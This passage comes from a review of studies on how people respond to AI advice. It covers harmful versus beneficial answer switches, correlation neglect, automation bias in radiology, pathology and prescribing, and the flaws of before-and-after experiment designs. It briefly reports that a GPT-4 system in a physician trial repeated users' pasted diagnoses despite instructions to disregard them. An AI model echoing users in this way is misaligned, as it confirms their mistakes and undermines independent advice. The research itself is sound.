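Someone who knows only that they are right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent can't work out how likely the AI is to be right when they disagree. That also depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree in 38 percent of cases, and the AI would be right in 63 percent of those. If the AI were right whenever the person was, they would disagree in only 10 percent of cases, and the AI would be right in all of them.

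People can also misjudge how much of the AI's evidence is new to them. Suppose a doctor sees a dark line on an X-ray but, finding no swelling, decides it is a growth zone. The software flags a fracture because of the same line. If the doctor treats this as new evidence, she counts the line twice, and it may outweigh the lack of swelling. A harmful switch made for this reason is an error of judgment that we can identify without hindsight.

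Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model this error, which economists call correlation neglect. In their model, the person and the AI each turn their evidence into a number, *E*, which is positive if it favors one answer and negative if it favors the other. (Formally, *E* is a log-likelihood ratio.) A person who ignores the overlap entirely decides by the sign of a simple sum:

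- *E*(person) + *t* × *E*(AI)

Here *t* is trust, where 1 means taking the AI's evidence at face value, and the overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Advice can make such a person less accurate than they would be alone if *λ* is greater than 1 − *t*/2, which at full trust means an overlap of more than half. Whether it does depends on how informative the AI's evidence is. At full trust and 90 percent overlap, the advice does harm unless the AI's evidence is at least 80 percent as informative as the person's.

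Below that threshold, a somewhat better AI can do more damage than a very weak one, because it gives the person more evidence to count twice. Distrust offers some protection, since at *t* = 0.5 no harm is possible unless the overlap exceeds 75 percent. The harm may also be small. If a person is right 70 percent of the time without the AI, the largest possible loss under the formulas is less than one percentage point at full trust and 90 percent overlap.

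The model also yields a switching rate, the share of all decisions that the AI's help changes. It equals the probability of being right alone, plus the probability of being right with the AI, minus twice the probability of being right both times. In the 1,000-case example, this is 70 + 77 − (2 × 67), or 13 percent, the same as the dominance strength. Neither measure separates harmful switches from beneficial ones, so Kong and colleagues use the switching rate to describe behavior and check the model against data, not to measure benefit.

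They tested the model on ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two older language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. In 2,199 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61 percent alone to 82 percent with the AI. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would have. The estimated overlap was also low, at 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama, so these workers were far from the range where double-counting does harm. The data rule out that the workers ignored the overlap completely but can't establish how much of it they recognized. For now, the harm from correlation neglect is better supported by the model's mathematics than by evidence from people using AI.

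Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that settled each disagreement using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92 percent of disagreements, compared with 70 percent for the workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 percent. Deferring more often was again the better policy, though it probably led to more harmful switches.

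### Deference as a fault in itself

Philosophers have considered a different form of the same objection. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, people negligently follow a system without checking accessible evidence that counts against it. In the strong kind, they know of this evidence and defer to the system anyway.

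Jovchevski and colleagues' main example of strong automation bias is an experiment in which Rosbach and colleagues had pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells. The experts adopted advice that contradicted their own estimate in 67 cases. This improved the result in 29 cases and overturned a correct estimate in the other 38. Jovchevski and colleagues classify those 38 as strong automation bias. They consider the objection that the experts may have been unsure and deferred rationally to a system they thought more reliable.

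Their first reply is that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what a system's performance warrants, however confident the person feels. Researchers judge this by results. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since well-placed trust also leads to some bad results, and the experts may have reasoned the same way in the 29 cases that ended well. The totals are stronger evidence against the experts, because switching led to 38 losses and 29 gains, a net loss at least by the study's own test of a correct estimate.

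The second reply is more convincing. A loan officer with little confidence in his own judgment thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with such incomes, but he defers to it because it is usually right. His low confidence doesn't excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. Jovchevski and colleagues call the decision biased if it proves incorrect, but the officer's reasoning would have been just as poor if the applicant had later defaulted.

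They also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which participants decided whether to cooperate with another player. Of those who had judged the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated without advice and 44 percent cooperated when advice labeled as coming from an AI recommended it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. The AI label itself seems to have influenced participants, which is hard to explain as ordinary self-doubt.

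Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias is a failure to act autonomously, which is wrong apart from any bad result. A radiologist who is confident that a lung nodule looks malignant, but discharges the patient because the software classifies it as benign, acts against their own beliefs. This argument doesn't cover people who are unsure. A broader argument is that workplaces can wear down people's sense of their own authority, for instance by requiring a written justification whenever they depart from the system's advice.

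Jovchevski and colleagues argue on moral grounds that when lives are at stake, a human decision-maker owes the people affected reasons that concern their particular case, and that "the system is usually right" is not enough. They accept that deference can be rational when a system is far better than people at a task people can't check. But if the wrong lies in deferring, many beneficial switches must involve it too. A doctor who defers to the software without thinking fails in this duty even when the software is right, and counting harmful switches will not capture that failure.

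### The case for counting outcomes

Putting a child's healthy foot in a cast is just as bad for the child when the doctor's decision was reasonable. The number of such cases matters to a hospital or regulator whether or not anyone was at fault. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that institutions should evaluate predictive systems by their effects on decisions and on people's lives, because accurate predictions often fail to improve either. A count of harmful switches measures one of these effects directly.

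The count also doesn't require a model of what the person could have known, and such a model is easy to get wrong. In the ChatBench data, the simulated rule outperformed workers who used GPT-4o but did 1.4 points worse than workers who used Llama. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the rule using only two rough signals, while the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. Treating the rule as the standard of good judgment would have penalized the workers for using information that the rule left out.

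Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, go further and argue that Guo and colleagues' framework works only when the decision problem is already settled, with known options and payoffs. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which path to take as a storm approaches. The AI recommends the shorter path, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and suffers a head injury. The AI answered the question correctly, but the hiker may have needed to ask a different one. This is also a problem for outcome counts, because a switch can be counted as harmful only if there is an agreed right answer. Benk and Sokol want to judge the process of deciding, though they admit that few people would call the hiker's choice a success.

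Outcome counts can also show where people need better information. If most harmful switches in a hospital occur on X-rays of feet, telling doctors that the software is unreliable there could prevent many of them, even if nobody was to blame for the earlier ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that the kind of information matters. On a set of visual reasoning puzzles, participants who saw the AI's probabilities recovered from 37.5 percent of its errors, while those who saw explanations written by a language model recovered from 16.2 percent. But participants who saw probabilities also agreed with fewer of the AI's correct predictions (75.8 percent, compared with 84.2 percent), and there was no statistical evidence that either kind of information improved accuracy.

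The same experiment shows why recovery from errors can't be the only goal. The researchers calculated from the data that a policy of automating selected cases would have recovered from only 31.2 percent of the AI's errors. It would still have been 69.5 percent accurate, compared with 60.5 percent for the participants who saw probabilities, because it would have agreed with 95 percent of the AI's correct predictions.

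Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only if they let people check the answer. They list 29 results from earlier experiments, and explanations clearly led to complementary performance in only five, all of which allowed such a check. Because they developed the theory to explain known results, these findings support it less than a successful prediction would. One of the five tasks was solving mazes. If the AI highlights a route to the exit, a person can trace it and see whether it runs through a wall. Someone who accepts an impossible route has made an error they could have seen at the time. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a hotel review fake doesn't let a person check the answer in this way.

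## What before-and-after designs can and cannot show

Researchers who count harmful switches assume that the wrong advice caused them. Recording a first judgment makes this assumption safer, but the advice isn't the only thing that changes between the two answers. The person has also had more time, looked at the case again and recorded an opinion. The advice may be unlike anything a real system would produce, and the answer key may be wrong.

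### Second thoughts without advice

People change their answers even when nobody advises them. Suppose a doctor has a 90 percent chance of reading a certain kind of X-ray correctly and makes a fresh attempt each time she sees one. Of 1,000 X-rays, she reads 900 correctly the first time. On a second reading, still without advice, she gets 90 of those wrong and corrects 90 of her 100 earlier mistakes, so her accuracy remains 90 percent.

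Random changes like these cancel out in the net gain, but they inflate both switch rates. The problem is worst on hard cases, where a correct first answer is more likely to be a lucky guess. Someone who guesses between two options, and later guesses again at random, will abandon half of their correct guesses.

The remedy is a control group that answers every case twice without advice. Researchers can then compare how often people in each group abandoned a correct first judgment on the cases the AI got wrong. If the rate is 30 percent with advice and 8 percent in the control group, the advice accounts for about 22 percentage points. The Leipzig X-ray experiment had no such group, and neither did Friedman and colleagues' well-known study of clinicians using diagnostic software.

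The melanoma counts give a rough estimate of how often clinicians would have changed their minds anyway. Clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis in 58 of the 853 cases in which the AI agreed with them (7 percent), but in 64 of the 146 in which the AI was wrong (44 percent). They also corrected 13 percent of their mistakes when the AI had made the same mistake, compared with 55 percent when the AI was right. Rereading alone is unlikely to explain gaps that large. Still, the 7 percent figure is probably too low, because the AI's agreement discourages clinicians from reconsidering and tends to occur on easier cases.

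### Commitment and the order of advice

Asking for a first judgment may also change how people use the advice. Someone who has committed to an answer may want to defend it, or may not want to reopen finished work. A before-and-after experiment would then produce fewer harmful switches than the same advice in a hospital where the software's answer is on the screen from the start. Experimenters test for this effect by comparing the before-and-after design with an AI-first design on the same cases.

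Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, divided 19 veterinary radiologists between the two designs. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI model that their employer was considering using. The eight who answered before seeing the AI's advice changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5 percent of those that disagreed with the AI. People judging hotel reviews switched in almost 30 percent of disagreements. The radiologists may have switched less often partly because of the effort of going back into a form with 33 entries to revise an answer.

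The 11 radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start followed it more often than those who answered first. When the AI flagged a finding, they marked it as present 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent in the other group. The AI showed a red flag only when its confidence reached 60 percent, so the researchers could also look for a jump in the radiologists' answers at that threshold. The flag raised the chance that a radiologist would report a finding by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and by 11 points in the other. Most of the difference came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health, and the order had little effect on critical ones.

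The AI's greater influence on the AI-first group made that group more accurate when the advice was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. On the findings with the most reliable answer key, the AI-first group was 96 percent accurate after correct advice, compared with 94 percent for the group that answered first. After wrong advice, the figures were 62 and 66 percent. With so few radiologists, this 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

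*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which laypeople judged criminal defendants. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The supposed AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. On the third case, 66.2 percent of the people who gave their judgment before seeing the AI's assessment were correct, compared with 36.8 percent of those who gave it afterwards.

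This comparison measures the effect of seeing wrong advice, but it doesn't establish that judging first protects people. Testing that requires comparing the answers both groups gave while they could see the advice. At that point, the group that judged first fell to 43.2 percent, against 34.2 percent for the AI-first group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The number of correct answers in the judgment-first group dropped from 49 to 32, so at least 17 people, or 35 percent of those who had been right, abandoned a correct judgment. Few of them adopted the AI's verdict. Only 10 people ended up agreeing with it, while 32 settled on "medium". A researcher who counted only moves to the AI's answer would miss much of the harm. But some of the 17 might have changed their minds without advice, and the experiment can't rule this out because nobody judged a case twice unaided. The second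 answer also used a different form, with buttons to confirm or modify the AI's assessment.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. Participants gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average guilt rating was 18 among people who had not yet seen the wrong assessment and 28 among those who had. But when the assessment was visible, the two groups were again almost equally accurate.

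Agudo and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which judging first did help. Green and Chen (2019) asked people to estimate the risk that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial, and people were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had people identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing wrong advice performed better and followed that advice less.

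The most recent test, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see a customized GPT-4's analysis either before or after making their own diagnosis. They worked on up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI-first group scored 85 percent, while the other group scored 75 percent before seeing the analysis and 82 percent after. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps by 8.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.1 to 16. The AI was usually right, scoring 87 percent by itself, so this result fits the idea that committing to an answer first prevents some beneficial switches.

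| Experiment | Result with advice | AI first | Judgment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Accuracy after correct advice | 96% | 94% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Accuracy after wrong advice | 62% | 66% |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | Correct on the case with wrong advice | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Agudo and colleagues, second experiment | Correct on all three cases with wrong advice | 29.5% | 31.3% |
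| Everett and colleagues | Average diagnostic score | 85% | 82% |

All five differences are in the direction expected from commitment, but most are small compared with their margins of error. Harmful switch rates from before-and-after experiments are therefore probably somewhat lower than the rates in workplaces where the advice comes first, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how much lower.

Everett and colleagues also found a problem peculiar to conversational AI. The physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system, and this appears to have influenced its advice even though it had instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the physician had gone first, but 3 percent when the AI had gone first. An AI that repeats the user's answers will contradict fewer correct judgments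 and confirm more mistakes, so the design no longer measures how people respond to an independent opinion. Experimenters can prevent this by generating the advice before the person answers.

### Planted errors

Accurate AI systems create few harm opportunities. If a system is wrong in 5 percent of cases and a doctor would be right in 80 percent of those, it takes 500 cases to produce 20 harm opportunities. If the system is wrong in 30 percent of cases, it takes about 83. Experimenters therefore often add errors deliberately, at rates that would be unacceptable in a hospital.

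The high rate of wrong advice can bias the results in either direction. People who notice several mistakes may become wary and resist wrong advice more than they would at work. Experimenters also often build up trust before the errors start, which could have the opposite effect. Agudo and colleagues put the error last in their first experiment and never put an error first in their second experiment.

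Planted errors can also be too obvious. All the witness statements about a defendant pointed the same way, and the wrong AI assessment always contradicted them. Only 25 of the 150 participants in the first experiment endorsed it. Real systems are more likely to err on borderline cases, where people are also less sure. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with radiology residents, used a subtler error, in which the AI rated the cancer risk of a benign breast finding as intermediate instead of low. Errors like this are easier to believe, but accepting one does less harm than accepting a complete reversal.

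The best remedy is to use a working system's own mistakes at their natural rate. Fogliato and colleagues used the model's own mistakes, but the X-rays had been selected to be difficult, so the mistakes did not occur at their natural rate. Keeping that rate requires many more cases. Researchers could use fewer cases by measuring the harmful switch rate with planted errors and multiplying it by how often harm opportunities occur in practice. This works only if people respond to rare errors as they do to frequent ones, which researchers could check by planting errors at different rates in different groups.

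### A disputed answer key

The veterinary experiment's answer key counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it. The researchers deliberately chose images on which these radiologists disagreed, and the radiologists' agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some radiologists counted as abandoning a correct judgment may therefore only have stopped agreeing with the majority.

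Even random mistakes in the key distort the counts. In the 1,000-case example, people made harmful switches in 30 of 100 harm opportunities and beneficial switches in 100 of the 200 cases in which only the AI was right. Suppose the key is wrong in 10 percent of these 300 disagreements. Ten beneficial switches now look harmful, and three harmful ones look beneficial:

- The harmful switch rate rises from 30 to 34 percent (37 of 110).
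- The beneficial switch rate falls from 50 to 49 percent (93 of 190).
- The net gain falls from 7 to 5.6 percentage points.

If the answer key is wrong for a share *e* of the disagreements, the measured net gain is the true net gain multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. People therefore look worse at telling good advice from bad than they are.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are more troublesome. If an AI detects something that most radiologists overlook, its answer will count as wrong under an answer key based on their votes. A doctor who sensibly accepts its advice will then appear to have made a harmful switch. Biopsies and later medical records are better evidence than votes. Where they don't exist, researchers can repeat the analysis on the least disputed cases, but these tend to be the easiest. In the defendant experiments there was no true verdict, and "correct" meant the verdict that earlier raters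 thought the statements suggested.

### Comparing groups with and without advice

Many experiments don't record people's judgments before they see advice. They compare the accuracy of people who see advice with that of people who don't, which shows only the net gain. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, for example, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists may have mostly ignored the AI, or they may have gained and lost equal numbers of correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to correlation neglect and a tendency to give the AI too little weight.

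Comparing accuracy with and without advice is more informative when researchers look only at cases where the advice is wrong. Following the advice can't correct a mistake in these cases, although a few people may still correct one despite the advice. Let *u* be the accuracy without advice on these cases and *v* the accuracy with it. The share of all judgments that change from correct to wrong is at least *u* − *v*, and it can't exceed either *u* or 1 − *v*. Dividing these limits by *u* gives a range for the harmful switch rate.

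*Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. If we treat these medians as averages, the readers lost between 32 and 61 correct detections in every 100 readings, so the harmful switch rate was between 45 and 86 percent. Matching each reader's two answers on the same case would give an exact count instead of a range.

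The control group must see the same cases as the assisted group. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, two groups classified the same 60 simulated tissue samples, but only one group saw an AI's label on each sample. The AI was always wrong on ten samples with a particular mix of light and dark cells. The unassisted group's accuracy on those ten samples provides *u* without any guess about how hard they were.

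*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) also included an unaided baseline. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten past intensive-care patients. Depending on the condition, they saw no AI output, a predicted risk of an emergency, notes highlighting relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and better performance meant more concern for emergencies and less for other patients (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025).

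*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages measure the change in how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. A loss of 100 percent means that they could no longer distinguish them at all, and a larger loss means that they were more worried about patients without emergencies than about patients with them.

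The baseline makes this strong evidence that misleading predictions did harm rather than just failing to help. But it doesn't give a harmful switch rate, because nobody rated the same patient before and after seeing the prediction. If average concern for an emergency patient falls from 8 to 5, every nurse may have become slightly less worried, or half of them may have almost stopped worrying while the rest stayed as worried as before. A hospital would want to know which, since a small drop in concern may not change what a nurse does.

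A randomized trial of 44 physicians, which Sánchez also reviews, had no unaided group. One group could consult a language model's ordinary suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Physicians in the second group reasoned less accurately, but part of the difference may exist because the model's usual advice helped the first group. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, so the trial also can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

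### The mammography experiment

The same problem affects a striking result on automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They graded each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

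| Radiologists | Correct ratings after correct advice | Correct ratings after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch and colleagues report no readings without AI. The 79.7 percent in the first row is inexperienced radiologists' accuracy with correct advice, on different images from those with wrong advice. The row therefore doesn't show that wrong advice made them lose three-quarters of the answers they would usually get right.

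The gap of 59.9 points therefore combines the help that correct advice gave with the errors that wrong advice caused, and the published figures fit different splits between these effects. If the two sets of images were equally hard and inexperienced radiologists would have rated 70 percent correctly alone, correct advice added about 10 points and wrong advice took away about 50. If they would have rated only 30 percent correctly, correct advice added about 50 points and wrong advice took away about 10.

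Some of the harm is probably real. When the AI suggested too high a grade, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than their experienced colleagues did. Sánchez says the experiment has strong internal validity because each radiologist received both kinds of advice. This design supports the conclusion that the advice had a large influence, but it doesn't measure how many correct judgments the wrong advice overturned.

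*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray interpretation, shows how much a baseline can matter. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If the researchers had recorded only the final answers, and both sets of images had been equally hard, they would have found an 18.2-point gap in accuracy between the two conditions, about three-quarters of it due to help from correct advice. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points, more than that of the group as a whole.

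A baseline can also confirm that the harm is large. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that didn't exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They must have abandoned at least 12 of those 19 ratings, or 63 percent. The very experienced readers gave 19 unremarkable ratings both times. Each of these groups had only three people, so the difference may be due as much to the individuals as to their experience.

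### Testing the counts

The usual test for paired answers is McNemar's test, which asks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. Unchanged answers play no part in it. If *B* answers change from wrong to right and *H* from right to wrong, the test statistic is:

- (*B* − *H*)² / (*B* + *H*)

If both directions are equally likely, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. The same calculation works for scores that rise or fall. Among the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The statistic is (52 − 12)²/(52 + 12), or 25, and chance alone would very rarely produce a difference this large.

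By contrast, the pathology experts who estimated tumor cells had 29 gains and 38 losses from adopting the AI's advice. That gives a statistic of only 1.2, so the net loss could easily be chance. When there are very few changes, researchers should calculate the probability exactly. The radiologists who assessed lung nodules made seven changes for the better and one for the worse, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

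McNemar's test compares the number of beneficial switches with the number of harmful ones, so it can miss serious harm. If there are a hundred of each, the statistic is zero. To find out whether wrong advice causes harm, researchers need to compare the harmful switch rate with the rate at which a control group abandons correct answers.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they rarely are. Some people defer more than others, and some wrong suggestions are more convincing. The 5,016 pairs of readings in the Leipzig experiment came from only three residents. If just 1 percent of the variation in the results came from lasting differences between residents, we would learn about as much about residents in general from those pairs as from 283 independent ones. In the mammography experiment, 27 radiologists made 324 readings with wrong advice, but they all saw the same 12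 errors.

Fogliato and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly drawing radiologists at random from their sample, keeping each one's answers together, and measuring how much the results varied. This allows for differences between radiologists but not for the choice of images. Everett and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between physicians and between cases, but they had only six cases, which limits what their study can show about diagnosis in general.

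The harmful switch rate is most uncertain when there are few harm opportunities. Six harmful switches in 20 opportunities give a rate of 30 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 15 to 52 percent, even if the cases are independent. In the experiment with planted breast-cancer risk estimates, 300 assessments were not enough for a clear result. Residents gave the correct rating in 72.7 percent of cases with correct advice and 62.0 percent with wrong advice, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 21.6 points. Even someone who resists wrong advice 20 times out of 20 could still have a true harmful switch rate of nearly 14 percent.

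## Before-and-after experiments with clinicians

Well before the current generation of AI, researchers were counting the correct diagnoses that clinicians dropped after consulting a computer. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) reports an experiment, run between 1995 and 1998, in which 216 clinicians at three American medical centers worked through difficult cases based on real patients. The clinicians were faculty internists, senior residents and fourth-year medical students in equal numbers. Each took nine of the 36 cases and wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses for each case, first alone and then after consulting one of two diagnostic programs, ILIAD or Quick Medical Reference (QMR).

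The clinicians assessed 1,935 cases, excluding those of one person whose data went missing. They listed the correct diagnosis in 764 cases before using the software and in 879 afterwards. They added it in 232 cases (12.0 percent) and dropped it in 117 (6.0 percent), a net gain of 5.9 percentage points. The 6 percent understates the risk to a clinician who started out right, because most of the first lists lacked the correct diagnosis. Clinicians dropped the correct diagnosis in 15 percent of the 764 cases they first had right, and added it in 20 percent of the 1,171 they first had wrong.

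Some of the 117 losses may not have been harmful switches in the strict sense, because the software's advice may have been correct. The program ranked diseases that fit the findings each clinician typed in, so two clinicians could get different advice about the same patient. A clinician could also drop a correct diagnosis that the program had listed. The scoring missed smaller changes, because a correct diagnosis that slipped from first place to fifth still counted as correct.

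Berner, Maisiak and colleagues, in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses*, recorded what the software displayed. They gave 70 internal medicine residents a few hours of training in QMR and two months to practice with it. Each resident then diagnosed four rare or atypical cases before and after using the program, and saved the last screen they viewed. In the 272 usable cases, the residents' diagnoses tended to change according to whether the correct one was among QMR's first ten suggestions, so misleading output probably caused at least some of the losses in experiments like this.

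Residents who already had the correct diagnosis in mind were also more likely to get QMR to display it near the top, perhaps because they knew which findings to enter. If the advice tends to be right when the doctor is right, wrong advice has fewer chances to overturn a correct judgment than the program's overall accuracy would suggest, and correct advice has fewer chances to fix a mistake. Everett and colleagues had much the same problem two decades later, when physicians pasted their own answers into a language model.

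Berner and colleagues found that the residents were strongly anchored to their first ideas. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a trial with 297 general practitioners, suggests the same. Some doctors saw a list of possible diagnoses before they began gathering information. Others first gave a diagnosis and then saw which alternatives they couldn't yet rule out. The early list raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points compared with a control group. The late list had no clear effect, though the result was compatible with a modest benefit.

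How much harm advice does also depends on the kind of answer people give. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, 76 participants, from students to consultants, used a program called ISABEL in 751 case episodes. They added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 episodes (12.5 percent) and never removed one. They had little reason to remove any, since there was no penalty for keeping extra diagnoses on the list. In their plans for what to do next, they added important tests in 70 episodes but dropped important tests in 44 (nearly 6 percent), a harm that scoring only the diagnoses would have missed.

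### Wrong advice about prescriptions

Reviews of medical software used to pay little attention to cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct decision. Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, searched the literature systematically and found few experiments designed to look for them. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the studies Goddard reviewed reported that this happened in 6 to 11 percent of cases. The 6 percent figure matches the share of all cases in which Friedman and colleagues' clinicians lost the right diagnosis.

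Goddard then ran an experiment with 26 British general practitioners. Each wrote prescriptions for 20 invented patient cases, ten of medium difficulty and ten hard, before and after seeing advice. The advice was correct 70 percent of the time. Over 520 cases, accuracy rose from 50.4 to 58.3 percent. The doctors changed a wrong prescription to a correct one in 13.1 percent of cases (about 68) and a correct one to a wrong one in 5.2 percent (about 27).

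Goddard chose at random which scenarios came with wrong advice, so the doctors should have been right at first about as often in those cases as in the others. This implies that they were right at first in about 79 of the 156 cases with wrong advice. If all 27 switches from a right answer to a wrong one followed wrong advice, the harmful switch rate was about 34 percent. By the same reasoning, the doctors accepted correct advice in about 38 percent of the roughly 180 cases where they received it after a wrong first answer.

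These two rates are so close that the doctors seem to have barely distinguished good advice from bad. If they had switched equally often whether the advice was right or wrong, accuracy would have risen by about 7.2 points, nearly as much as the actual 7.9. Accuracy rose mainly because most of the advice was correct. With advice that was right only half the time, the same two rates would have produced almost no gain. These estimates are rough. With 79 harm opportunities, the margin of error on the 34 percent is about 10 points either way.

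### Tumor cells under time pressure

Images make the advice easier to control, since every participant sees the same output. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first published the experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated tumor-cell percentages. They made 38 harmful switches and 29 beneficial ones in 560 assisted assessments. The AI was a working detection model the researchers had trained on one set of breast cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because those images came from other collections.

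The experts judged half of the images in each round under a ten-second countdown. Errors in the table are average distances from the true percentage, in percentage points. The reliance score runs from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate).

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average reliance score | 0.49 | 0.55 |
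| Harmful switches | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error after a harmful switch | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The countdown made people rely on the AI more, but it did not increase the number of harmful switches. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the switches more severe, because the final estimates were further from the truth. The evidence for this is weak. Each condition had only 19 switches and the errors varied widely, so the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6 points, even if we treat the switches as independent. The increase in general reliance is better supported, but it could help or harm, depending on how often the AI is right. A ten-second timer is also an odd way to simulate a pathologist's time pressure, which comes from the number of specimens to review rather than a time limit on each one.

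In their 2026 follow-up, Rosbach and colleagues used the same data to study anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. They fitted a statistical model that treats each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's number had nearly as much weight as the expert's own, and its weight grew under time pressure.

Some of that weight may have nothing to do with the advice. Suppose an expert's first estimate is too high. On seeing the image again two weeks later, the expert would probably give a lower estimate even without help. If the AI's estimate is reasonably good, the new estimate will also be closer to the AI's, and the model would wrongly attribute the change to the advice. The reliance score has a similar weakness because it ignores the direction of a change. An expert who first says 30 percent, sees the AI's estimate of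 50 percent and then says 20 percent has moved away from the advice but still gets a score of 0.25.

### Students and qualified radiographers

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. The researchers gave each participant three examinations, chosen at random from a set of 21 covering hands, arms and elbows. Participants looked for abnormalities alone, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations, or 57 percent. This low accuracy was useful for the experiment because about 120 of the 282 possible readings came with wrong advice.

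If every examination appeared equally often, the changes in accuracy given earlier (up 13.4 points when the AI was right, down 4.8 when it was wrong) amount to at least 7.7 corrections and 2.1 losses per 100 readings. The true numbers could be higher because changes in opposite directions cancel out. On these figures, an AI that was barely better than chance still raised overall accuracy by 5 to 6 points.

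Since the students' accuracy fell by twice the average when the AI was wrong, the qualified radiographers' accuracy must have fallen little or not at all. Students also did worse with AI feedback when the examination contained an abnormality. All participants reported less trust in the AI by the end, which is reasonable given how often it was wrong.

### Four diagnostic tasks compared

Campagner and colleagues applied their set of indices to four experiments with clinicians, all of whom answered before seeing the AI's advice:

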